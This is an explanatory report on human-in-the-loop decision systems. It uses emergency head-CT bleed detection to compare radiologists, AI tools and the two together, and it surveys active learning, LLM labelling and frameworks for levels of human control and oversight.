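# Human-in-the-loop decision systems in high-stakes domains: where human oversight adds value beyond automation

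## What a human in the loop is, and what adding value means

A human-in-the-loop decision system divides a decision between a model and a person. The model produces a score, forecast or recommendation, and the person adds to it, approves it or changes it before the decision takes effect. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and insurers use such systems, often for decisions the model could make alone.

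In emergency radiology, for example, a patient who has fallen may have a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head. Within minutes, software estimates the probability of bleeding inside the skull and marks the suspect regions. A radiologist looks at the image and the probability, then writes the report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to illustrate its framework for human oversight. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examines the task in 67 Moscow medical organisations, where radiologists worked with three commercial tools between April 2022 and December 2024.

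### From a score to a decision

The number on the radiologist's screen is a prediction, an estimate of a fact that nobody knows yet. A decision also requires judgment, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* as working out how good or bad each possible action would be in each possible state of the world.

Suppose the software gives a 0.30 probability that a scan shows a bleed. Whether to treat it as one depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) works through an example that applies directly here, assigning a loss of 20 to acting when nothing is wrong and 80 to holding back when something is wrong. The expected loss is then (1 − 0.30) × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better. If the two mistakes were equally bad, holding back would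 be better at the same probability. In general, acting is better whenever the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses, which here is 20/100, or 0.20.

If a patient is too frail for surgery, the consequences of each choice change but the probability does not, and people have cases like this in mind when they say that a doctor must decide. But Agrawal and colleagues point out that much of a radiologist's work is also prediction, because the report tells another physician how likely a condition is, and that physician may be better placed to weigh the consequences. They also assume in their model, but did not test, that only humans can supply judgment. A radiology department can set a threshold of 0.20 once and have the software apply it to every scan. People still weighed the consequences in that case, but they did so months earlier and for a typical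 patient. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the process further into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the scan, these would be the score, a flag advising urgent review, the signed report and the transfer to surgery, and a person can be involved in only one of these steps.

The decision about the scan is high-stakes because the worst outcome is severe. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a death rate of 40% within a month of a bleed inside the skull and 54% within a year. The decision is also hard to reverse. Most of the growth of a bleed happens in the first 6 to 24 hours, so a patient wrongly sent home with a clean report loses time that a later correction cannot restore. The harm also falls on the patient, who chose neither the software nor its threshold. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission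 uses similar criteria. In its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (January 2020), it tells organisations to set the degree of human involvement mainly by the probability and severity of harm, and lists reversibility among the other factors. By that standard, an online shop needs no human involved in recommending food to its customers.

### In, on and over the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system's output takes effect only after a person supplies, approves or changes something. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A human is *over the loop* when a person sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its results in aggregate.

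The Moscow radiologists were in the loop because they issued the reports. If the software had released every low-scoring scan as normal while a radiologist watched the list and could call any scan back, that radiologist would have been on the loop. Moscow also had experts over the loop, who checked a random sample of 80 scans each month for each tool in use.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two by asking what happens if the person is removed. If decisions stop, the person was in the loop; if they continue, the person was on the loop. By this test, a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop, however routine it has become. A radiologist who approves reports without opening the images is then as much in the loop as one who studies every slice, because the phrase describes the person's causal role regardless of whether they pay attention. Wilson,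 Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase for roughly this reason. They argue that writers and commentators use "human in the loop" to suggest safety, much as "greenwashing" suggests environmental care, without examining what the person does.

Sources also use the terms differently. The PDPC treats "on the loop" and "over the loop" as synonyms, and Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as a form of "on the loop". *Principles into Practice*, a guide that takes its examples from military systems, distinguishes the two and describes "over the loop" as strategic oversight without detailed control. More detailed schemes of control add further labels.

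### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

A reader of scans, whether human or software, can miss a real bleed (a miss, or false negative) or report a bleed on a clean scan (a false alarm, or false positive). Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the reader finds.

In the Moscow sample, 1,101 of 3,409 scans showed bleeding. The tools alone missed 45 of these, for a sensitivity of 95.9%. Radiologists who could see the tools' output missed 12, for a sensitivity of 98.9%. The difference in false alarms was far larger. Among the 2,308 scans without bleeding, the tools wrongly flagged 293 and the radiologists 4.

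Sensitivity means little without that second count, since software that flagged every scan would score 100%. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more bleeds but also produces more false alarms, or at best the same number. False alarms also take up the attention that human oversight depends on. In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists' median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds on scans that the software had wrongly flagged.

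### Three comparisons

Whether the radiologist adds anything depends on which of these one compares: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that they perform better together than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is a harder test when the AI is stronger than the person.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 head scans, 100 show bleeding. This rate is close to the 10.5% that Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, found among 2,960 scans at a German university hospital.

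| Who decides (invented scores) | Bleeds found, of 100 | Bleeds missed | False alarms, of 900 clean scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 85 | 15 | 30 |
| Model alone | 94 | 6 | 30 |
| Radiologist with model | 90 | 10 | 30 |

The radiologist in the bottom row accepts some of the model's correct flags and dismisses others. A researcher who tests only the radiologist, with and without the model, finds that the radiologist catches five more bleeds per hundred with it. This is a successful case of augmentation. But the hospital would have found another four by letting the model decide alone, and the researcher can't discover that without also testing the model alone, as in the middle row.

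Such studies are the norm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those effects came with a test of the AI alone. People with AI did better on average than people alone across the full set, but across the 171 they did worse on average than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 171 may not be typical of the rest. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), explains that the gap matters because people who speak of the potential of human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since otherwise they would use the better of the two.

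Even the full table can mislead when one option misses fewer bleeds but raises more false alarms. Suppose the model alone raised 120 false alarms instead of 30. With a miss weighted at 80 and a false alarm at 20, its total would be 6 × 80 + 120 × 20 = 2,880, compared with 1,800 for the radiologist alone and 1,400 for the pair. The pair would now have the lowest total without finding any more bleeds than before. The model alone would be best only if a miss were more than 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is not an absurd view for bleeding in the head. A claim of synergy therefore depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, whether or not the researcher states it.

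Head CT studies seldom compare radiologists alone, the software alone, and the two together. Khoruzhaya and colleagues had no group of radiologists working without the tools, so their study can show that the pair beat the software but not whether the software helped the radiologists. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), which formally defines synergy, calls the half that involves beating the software alone "AI augmentation". The pair's margin over the software should be treated with some caution, because the experts who settled the right answer for each scan could see both the radiologists' reports and the tools' results. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* appears to show full synergy. It covers 682 patients scanned after head injuries and reports better detection from junior radiologists and the tool combined than from either alone.

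A reader and an AI tool can miss fewer findings when their results are combined on paper than when the reader decides how to use the tool. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports that adding a tool to a first reader raised sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0%, but calls the combined result a theoretical upper bound because it assumes that the reader makes ideal use of the tool. In the Moscow data, for example, radiologists who were free to consult or ignore the tools missed 12 bleeds, all of which the tools had flagged. A rule that counted every flag from either the radiologists or the tools would have missed none, but it would have included all the tools' false alarms.

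### Value that accuracy does not measure

Average accuracy can hide a rare but serious failure. Imagine a hospital that scans 20 heads a day, two of them with bleeding, and a software update that makes the model return near-zero scores for a week before anyone notices. The model misses fourteen bleeds, but its sensitivity over the year falls by less than two percentage points, and a trial run in any other week would miss the failure entirely. A radiologist who sees on the first morning that no scans have been flagged, and asks why, would prevent most of the harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They count a person taking over when the system fails as the least demanding form of success, well short of synergy.

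However, the radiologist in the invented table also dismissed correct flags, and so missed four more bleeds per hundred than the model alone. At this hospital that comes to about 29 a year, twice as many as would be missed in the bad week. With these numbers, keeping a radiologist in the loop purely as insurance loses more patients than it saves, and someone would catch the fault just by checking the daily count of flags. Different numbers could reverse the result, so an argument from rare harm needs an estimate of how rare and severe the harm is, and how likely the person is to notice it.

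The other kind of value is having someone answerable for the decision, who can give the patient's family reasons and whom a hospital or a court can hold responsible. The radiologist need not be more accurate than the software to provide this, but must have had a real chance to decide otherwise. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and hold that overseers are morally responsible if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation and control over their own actions. Without these conditions, a hospital can blame a radiologist who could not have acted differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator, similarly warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve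 outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system does.

### Kinds of evidence, and why they may disagree

Surveys of machine learning systems and frameworks for human control describe the roles that people hold. Theoretical work identifies when a person could improve on a model at all. Head-to-head tests, laboratory experiments and clinical trials measure performance under controlled conditions, while records of deployed systems and workplace studies show what people do in practice. Legal and ethical analyses cover reasons for human oversight other than accuracy.

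These sources may disagree without any of them being wrong. Some compare the pair with the person alone and others with the model alone, and as the invented scores show, the two comparisons can give opposite results. The sources also study different participants, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, paid online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. The pooled estimates do not establish how people's learning or skill changes over longer periods, when a radiologist would form habits with a tool.

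Sometimes nobody can establish what the right answer was. Experts can reread a head scan years later, but they can't find out what a defendant would have done if a judge had released them without bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes can be observed. They dealt with part of it in a Wisconsin court by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment. This let them estimate how the assessment affected the judge's errors. Because the algorithm never decided a case alone, they could only calculate upper and lower bounds for the comparison with the algorithm alone.

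## What the surveys say people still do in machine learning systems

The Moscow radiologists worked with finished software, but surveys of human-in-the-loop machine learning deal mostly with an earlier stage, when people help build the model by labelling examples, correcting its mistakes or telling engineers which details matter. Someone who labels head scans for training influences every later result but can't stop any of them. Wilson and colleagues accept the word "loop" for this work because the person's feedback changes the model, but they point out that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. A survey can therefore list many benefits of human involvement without covering oversight by the radiologist who signs the report.

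### Who controls the learning

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) divides the field by who controls the training. Suppose a hospital wants a model that uses emergency notes to identify whether a patient collapsed from a bleed inside the skull, a blocked artery in the brain, or a seizure.

In *active learning*, the system controls the learning process. The software picks a note, a neurologist labels it "seizure", and the software picks another. The neurologist has no way to explain that a bitten tongue was the reason for the label, or point out that the last five notes were all alike.

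In *interactive machine learning*, the person and the model share control. The neurologist notices that the model labels every confused patient's note as bleeding, corrects a few of those labels, checks what changed and chooses what to correct next. Wilson and colleagues, writing in May 2026, think decision systems of this kind are still far from ready for high-stakes settings.

In *machine teaching*, the expert controls what the model learns and in what order. The neurologist might start with the typical signs of each condition and leave patients who have two conditions for later. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues also cover curriculum learning, in which people arrange the training examples in a useful order, and explainable AI, which gives people reasons for a model's output.

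The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* stretches the term further, treating all reinforcement learning as a human-in-the-loop method, even when the trained system ends up working alone. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good behaviour. Where nobody can write down a formula for the reward, people can compare the system's outputs instead, a method developers used for ChatGPT. By the test that Baum and Laux propose, the people who compared outputs are not in the loop once the trained system works without them.

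### The active learning cycle

Active learning is the easiest of the three to describe exactly. Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, set out a cycle that, with a person as the labeller, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person labels a small starting set, and an engineer trains a first model on it.
2. The model gives every unlabelled record a probability for each class.
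3. A query strategy, which is a rule for ranking records, picks a batch.
4. A person labels the batch.
5. The engineer adds the batch to the training set, retrains the model and returns to step 2.
6. The project stops when the budget runs out or when the model stops improving.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used this cycle to train models that detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds, for 530 in all. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. In 39% of these projects the cycle ended when the budget ran out, and in 30% it ended after a test against a held-back set of correct answers.

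Most of those projects picked records by uncertainty, which three common formulas measure differently. Let p₁ be the highest probability the model gives any class for a record, and p₂ the second highest.

- **Least confidence** = 1 − p₁. The rule picks the record with the highest score.
- **Margin** = p₁ − p₂. The rule picks the record with the lowest score.
- **Entropy** = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, summed over all the classes k. The rule picks the record with the highest score.

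Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. With three classes it reaches its maximum of 1.58 when each has a probability of one third.

The hospital's model might produce these probabilities for three unlabelled patient records:

| Record (invented) | Bleed | Blocked artery | Seizure | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.06 | 1.37 |
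| B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.27 | **1.48** |

For record A, least confidence is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 and the margin is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06. The entropy is 0.48 × 1.06 + 0.42 × 1.25 + 0.10 × 3.32 = 1.37, where the second number in each product is −log₂ of the first.

Each rule selects a different record for the neurologist. Least confidence uses only the probability of the most likely class, which is lowest in record A. Margin selects record B, where the model rates a seizure very unlikely and a bleed and a blocked artery about equally likely. Entropy uses the probabilities of all three classes and selects record C, where the two less likely causes both remain possible.

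A doctor would probably want to settle record B first, because a drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with a blocked artery and kill one with a bleed. The margin rule picks the same record, but only by luck, because none of the formulas includes the harm a mistake would do. The neurologist's time therefore goes to whatever is most uncertain, whether or not it matters to a patient.

With only two classes, the three rules always produce the same ranking because p₂ is 1 − p₁. Hakimi and colleagues had two classes, hostile and not hostile, so their entropy results also hold for the other two rules.

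Choosing records by uncertainty can also produce redundant labels. If the model is uncertain about one unusual kind of note, the fifty most uncertain notes may all be of that kind, and labelling the fiftieth adds little once the others are labelled. Diversity strategies address this by picking records unlike those already labelled. Core-Set, for example, repeatedly picks the record furthest from its nearest labelled record, while BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity.

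### The ideal labeller

The textbook cycle assumes a labeller who is never wrong, never gets tired and costs nothing. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues list these assumptions and say that all of them fail in practice.

Labellers disagree often enough that some of them must be wrong. Hakimi and colleagues hired six German speakers through a crowdwork site to label comments, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.43 or 0.49, depending on the round. An outside expert who labelled 120 of the same comments matched the majority view on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous.

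Active learning probably makes this worse, because it sends people the difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how experts, other careful readers and large language models (LLMs) label the same texts. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed with one another, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. The study sorted texts by disagreement among finished models, which isn't quite the same as uncertainty in a model under training. If the pattern holds for that uncertainty too, a single person's label is least dependable on the records that active learning picks. A hospital could ask three neurologists to read each record, but its budget for 530 labels would then cover only 176 records.

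Active learning users seem to have run into this problem. Romberg and colleagues questioned users, who named hard cases as their biggest obstacle, followed by working with several labellers.

Labelling can be distressing as well as tiring. The crowdworkers in the TikTok study read xenophobic comments for pay, and Hakimi and colleagues give the psychological risk of such work as one reason to reduce it. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or about 8 cents each. A neurologist's time costs far more, and labelling takes time away from patients.

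Active learning is meant to save labelling time, but it doesn't always. Hakimi and colleagues compared four query strategies with picking comments at random, and none was reliably better. With human labels, the entropy strategy scored an average of 0.658 over the rounds, and random picking scored 0.647. They had already used a language model to filter out comments that didn't concern immigration, which left less for a query strategy to find, so the result may not hold for an unfiltered collection.

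Given labellers like these, it isn't surprising that Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues find a trend towards automating most machine learning tasks. Active learning had already let software choose which examples to label, and labelling was the obvious next candidate for automation.

### Four stages in health records

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning for healthcare* (Yuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes what people do at four stages of a machine learning project, from raw data to daily use. The short commentary draws on a literature search about electronic health records (patients' digital notes, test results and prescriptions) and cites eleven studies as examples of human involvement.

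The first stage is data preparation, where most of the recent work concerns labelling. Bull and colleagues (2023) built a platform where a model suggests labels and clinicians confirm or correct them. On two databases, the platform quickly produced accurate models from fewer labels. Other teams used similar methods to detect unauthorised access to patient files and to remove identifying details from free text. Yuan and colleagues found little work on combining data from different sources or filling in missing values, although errors there can damage a model just as badly.

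The next task is feature engineering, the choice of quantities a model will work with, such as the fall in blood pressure over six hours instead of the raw readings. Yuan and colleagues report that Salam and colleagues (2019) involved people in this task and produced new features of comparable quality up to 20 times faster than the original methods. The speedup is impressive, but the task matters less than it used to because neural networks now derive most features directly from the data, as the commentary acknowledges.

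In the third stage, model development, people can change what the model has learned or what it is trained to achieve. Sheng and colleagues (2020) had doctors edit a knowledge graph, a map of medical concepts and their causal links that software had extracted from patient records. This made the resulting system more accurate and easier to interpret. Tari and colleagues (2016) intervened earlier, adding people's preferences to the training target alongside the correct labels. Yuan and colleagues note that researchers working on this stage have paid too little attention to fairness between groups of patients, and suggest that either method could be used to improve it.

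The last stage, deployment, comes closest to the radiologist's job. In one study, doctors double-checked infections that a model had found, and in another they double-checked drug doses that a model had suggested. To spare doctors some of this work, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model handle simple cases and pass difficult ones to a medical expert, which is a form of deferral. Two other teams asked clinicians to name the concepts that a model's explanations should include, and found that this had advantages over explanations the software produced alone.

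However, Yuan and colleagues add that most of these deployments were simulations on past records. This seriously limits the evidence about the double-checking role in particular. Researchers can compare a suggested dose with the dose a patient received years ago, but this doesn't show whether a doctor on a night shift would have noticed a wrong one. The commentary also predicts that performance will get worse with new patients.

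### The roles that people keep

The two surveys divide the field differently, one by control and the other by stage, but both include the same four roles for people. Language models can now do part of the work in each role.

| What the person does | Kind of training | Example from health records | What language models can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels examples | Active learning | Clinicians confirm or correct suggested labels | Label a whole collection |
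| Supplies knowledge that labels leave out | Machine teaching, curriculum learning | Doctors edit the causal links in a knowledge graph | Suggest and rank features |
| Gives feedback during training | Interactive machine learning | People's preferences become part of the training target | Judge outputs in a person's place |
| Helps to explain the model | Explainable AI | Clinicians name the concepts that explanations use | Write reasons to go with labels |

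The table omits checking a finished model's results because the two surveys overlap little there. Yuan and colleagues cover it in part of one stage, while Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues organise their survey around training. The surveys therefore overlap most on the roles furthest from an actual patient.

The surveys also build on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) describes two earlier surveys with much the same list. Chai and Li's survey covers people who extract, combine, clean and label data. Wu and colleagues' survey covers data processing, training and finished systems, and Yuan and colleagues cite it when they introduce the subject. Later reviews build on these surveys. *Closing the AI-Loop* cites Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues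 for the claim that human involvement lets models adapt to changing conditions, and describes the advantages as "evident".

Evaluating models is one human role that gets more attention in recent work. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* makes evaluation a separate phase between learning and deployment, whereas Yuan and colleagues have no separate stage for it.

### What language models have taken over

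Yuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 could help with labelling. In 2025, Xia and colleagues described uses for language models at almost every step of the active learning cycle. A language model can label the starting set, choose which records to label next, and write and label new records. People often remain as a fallback. In one design, a language model labels each text and gives its reasons, a second program estimates the quality of each label, and people redo the labels rated lowest.

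Xia and colleagues still called human labelling the most accurate method, though expensive. They also warned that when a language model labels text that a language model wrote, its errors can reinforce themselves, and the results can look better than they are. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also change the labels.

Hakimi and colleagues tested the substitution directly. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for training, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled the same comments and about 21,000 more, answering the same two questions as the crowdworkers. Hakimi and colleagues then trained four kinds of small classifier on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. They scored the classifiers with macro-F1, which reflects both misses and false alarms, averages over the two classes and has a maximum of 1.

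When trained on identical comments, three of the four classifiers scored almost the same with either set of labels, differing by at most 0.004. The fourth scored 0.760 with the language model's labels and 0.726 with the human ones. With the full set, the language model's labels produced the better classifier in three of the four cases, and labelling cost $28 in total instead of $316. The language model's advantage therefore came mostly from labels cheap enough to buy in bulk. The correct answers in the test came from the same six crowdworkers, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the human labels.

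People still shaped this result in ways that the cost figures leave out. In an early trial with a single broad question, the human labellers hardly agreed, so Hakimi and colleagues split it into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The split also helped the language model, GPT-5.2, which marked 30.2% of the comments as hostile with the single question and 21.8% with two, compared with 21.7% in the human-labelled test set. Human labels were also needed to discover that the model still overcounted hostility in comments about border control, where its rate was 49 percentage points above the human one.

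Replacing human labellers with GPT-5.2 also affects the people who check the finished classifier. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2's labels. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence comments would therefore see a smaller share of the mistakes. Automating an early role can make a later one harder, which is easy to miss in a survey that treats each stage separately.

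For labels that need expertise, the expert's job seems to be changing rather than disappearing. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models used a small amount of expert input to revise a codebook, the written rules that labellers follow, until it outperformed one that experts had developed by hand. Having experts edit or verify the revisions directly didn't appear to be the best use of their time. The paper recommends that they concentrate on difficult cases and give feedback in a form the models can use.

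This only works if the experts can settle the difficult cases, and sometimes neither they nor the models can. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examines evaluative language (words that express approval or disapproval) and finds that neither people nor models agree among themselves enough for their labels to be worth training on. The labellers were not native speakers of English, and the guidelines didn't say whether to count implied judgements, so better instructions might have helped both people and models. The study recommends checking on every new task whether a language model outperforms trained people. That seems sensible, especially for medical notes, since the crowdworkers in the TikTok study were judging comments that any fluent speaker could read. Tests that include experts are needed to show whether they still judge better than models.

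Practitioners surveyed by Romberg and colleagues still expected to need human labels. Of the respondents who had ever run short of labelled data, 94% said that the shortage remained a limiting factor, and only 30% thought that data written by generative AI was a workable solution for their own tasks. But those answers date from December 2024 and January 2025, before the model that Hakimi and colleagues used existed, and only two of the 33 projects had used a language model with a billion parameters or more. The sample also leaned towards people who like active learning, since Romberg and colleagues had written personally to 601 people who had published papers about it.

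### Techniques without comparisons

These surveys show well what a person can do in a machine learning project. Finding out whether the person is worth including requires running the project with and without them, and the surveys rarely recommend that comparison. Yuan and colleagues quantify the benefit in only one of their eleven studies, the 20-fold gain in speed. For the others, they report that accuracy or interpretability improved, or that labelling took less work, without saying by how much. When a doctor double-checks a model's list of infections, only a comparison of the list before and after the check would show whether the doctor removed false alarms, deleted real infections or approved everything.

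For *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026) systematically screened 1,115 records and kept 90. They could classify the design of 48 systems. In 34 of these, the user could send feedback or new knowledge back into the system, and in the other 14 the user only received a result. They describe the user in those 14 as out of the loop, although a doctor who reads the result and then decides on treatment is in the loop in the sense that matters for the patient. The count shows how common feedback channels are, but not whether the feedback improves decisions.

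The techniques also leave out much of what a hospital would need to know. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) observes that studies usually treat the human in the loop as part of an algorithm, someone who verifies, corrects and supplies new training data. They don't specify who is responsible for what, when a person should step in or whom to call when something goes wrong.

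Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make the strongest claim of these reviews. They describe four ways for clinicians and AI to work together: the clinician verifies each output, takes it as extra information, teaches the system through corrections, or stays in command with the AI only in support. They write that across these arrangements, people with AI "consistently" outperform both automated systems and clinicians alone. That would be synergy in nearly every part of medicine. But their review is narrative, with no pooled results and no standard procedure for extracting data from the studies. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, which did include tests of the AI alone, point the other way on average.

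The review's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion. It reports that radiologists detect more breast cancers in screening with AI than without it, but this comparison measures augmentation and doesn't include AI alone. For patient monitoring, it reports that AI can cut the alarm burden by up to 80% compared with simple fixed-threshold alarms. A nurse answers the alarms in both cases, so the figure measures the benefit of a better filter and can't show what the nurse adds.

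## How the literature divides human control into layers

A hospital that has a doctor double-check a model must decide what the doctor sees, what they can change and how long they have. The machine learning surveys leave most of these choices open. Other schemes, the oldest from the 1970s, cover them. These schemes sort human control by who acts, when a person can step in, or what the person is trying to correct, so the same doctor can seem to have a lot of control in one scheme and very little in another.

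### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles that search for objects and recover them. Their scale has ten levels, from full control by the operator to full control by the computer. The table paraphrases the scale as it appears in two later papers, *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019). It also adds what each level could mean for a head scan.

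| Level | What the computer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| 2 | Offers alternatives | Software lists possible diagnoses |
| 3 | Narrows them down | Software lists the likeliest two |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software suggests "bleed" |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The report goes out once the radiologist signs |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The report goes out after ten minutes unless the radiologist objects |
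| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The radiologist gets a notice of every report sent |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | The radiologist can look reports up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it so decides | The software chooses which reports to mention |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The radiologist hears nothing |

The steps measure different things. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how much of the choice the computer prepares, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. A radiologist can't stop a report at level 7 or level 9, but at level 7 is told it has gone out and so knows to phone the ward.

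Baum and Laux argue that the scale obscures its most important division, between levels 5 and 6, where the person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. If the radiologist has to leave for another patient, the report waits at level 5 but goes out unread at level 6. Level 6 is better for a patient whose bleed the software found, but a patient whose bleed it missed is better off waiting for the radiologist.

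A single number also can't describe a tool that automates one part of the work and leaves another to the radiologist. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Head CT software, for example, can have a high level of automation for analysis and a very low one for choosing an action.

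*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that the original scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. One example would be software that outlines a bleed automatically and lets the radiologist redraw the outline. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* reports a stronger criticism from Dekker and Woods, who think such lists make design look like magic because the lists assume that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

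### When the person can step in

The terms in, on and over the loop classify human control by when a person acts and whether the system can run without them. Baum and Laux divide the timing further, into watching decisions live, reviewing them afterwards, and setting limits before the system runs. The last two are over the loop by the definitions used here.

Human control counts as live oversight if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Otherwise, it is later review. If a hospital holds the night's reports until a radiologist checks them at seven in the morning, the radiologist can still correct errors before they affect patients. A check one minute after release can only improve later decisions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classifies its own setting as later review because the overseers checked the system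 periodically.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the driver must confirm; on the loop for the choice of route, which the driver can overrule; and over the loop for emergency braking, which happens too fast to stop but whose sensitivity the driver can adjust beforehand. The labels therefore mean little unless they refer to a specific decision.

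Even then, official labels can be imprecise. The PDPC gives satellite navigation as an example of a human over the loop, although the driver picks the route. It also describes the ride-hailing company Grab as having no human in the loop, because nobody could review more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. But Grab keeps reviewing the model's performance, which puts its staff over the loop in the sense used here.

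Practitioners often treat the positions as stages. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee from the energy industry wants people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. But a good record from the first stage reflects the combined work of the software and the person, so it is weak evidence of how well the software would perform alone unless someone has kept its outputs from before the person corrected them.

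For AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable where live monitoring is too slow. Similarly, the first step in Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents is to assess the risks and limit the agents' powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026).

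A person's position in the process doesn't show whether they think independently. One radiologist reads the scan before opening the software's score, while another looks only where the software has drawn a box. Both sign at the same point, but only the first provides a separate check. Baum and Laux treat independence as a second dimension and ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system.

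### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues classify human oversight by what the person is trying to correct. Their *task layer* contains the work itself: the scan, the software, the radiologist who uses it and the hospital's procedures. They place three layers of oversight around it. *Real-time oversight* corrects single outputs, *systemic oversight* changes how the system behaves across many cases, and *compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. Overseers in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They must also have been given the job, so a porter who happens to notice a wrong flag doesn't count as an overseer, even though noticing it is useful.

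Oversight in this framework can reduce harm in three increasingly demanding ways:

- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. To do so safely, they must know what is going on at that moment.
- **Error detection.** The system keeps running, and the person finds its wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The errors must be detectable, the person must be able to recognise them, and there must be an intervention that works.
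- **Synergy.** The person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

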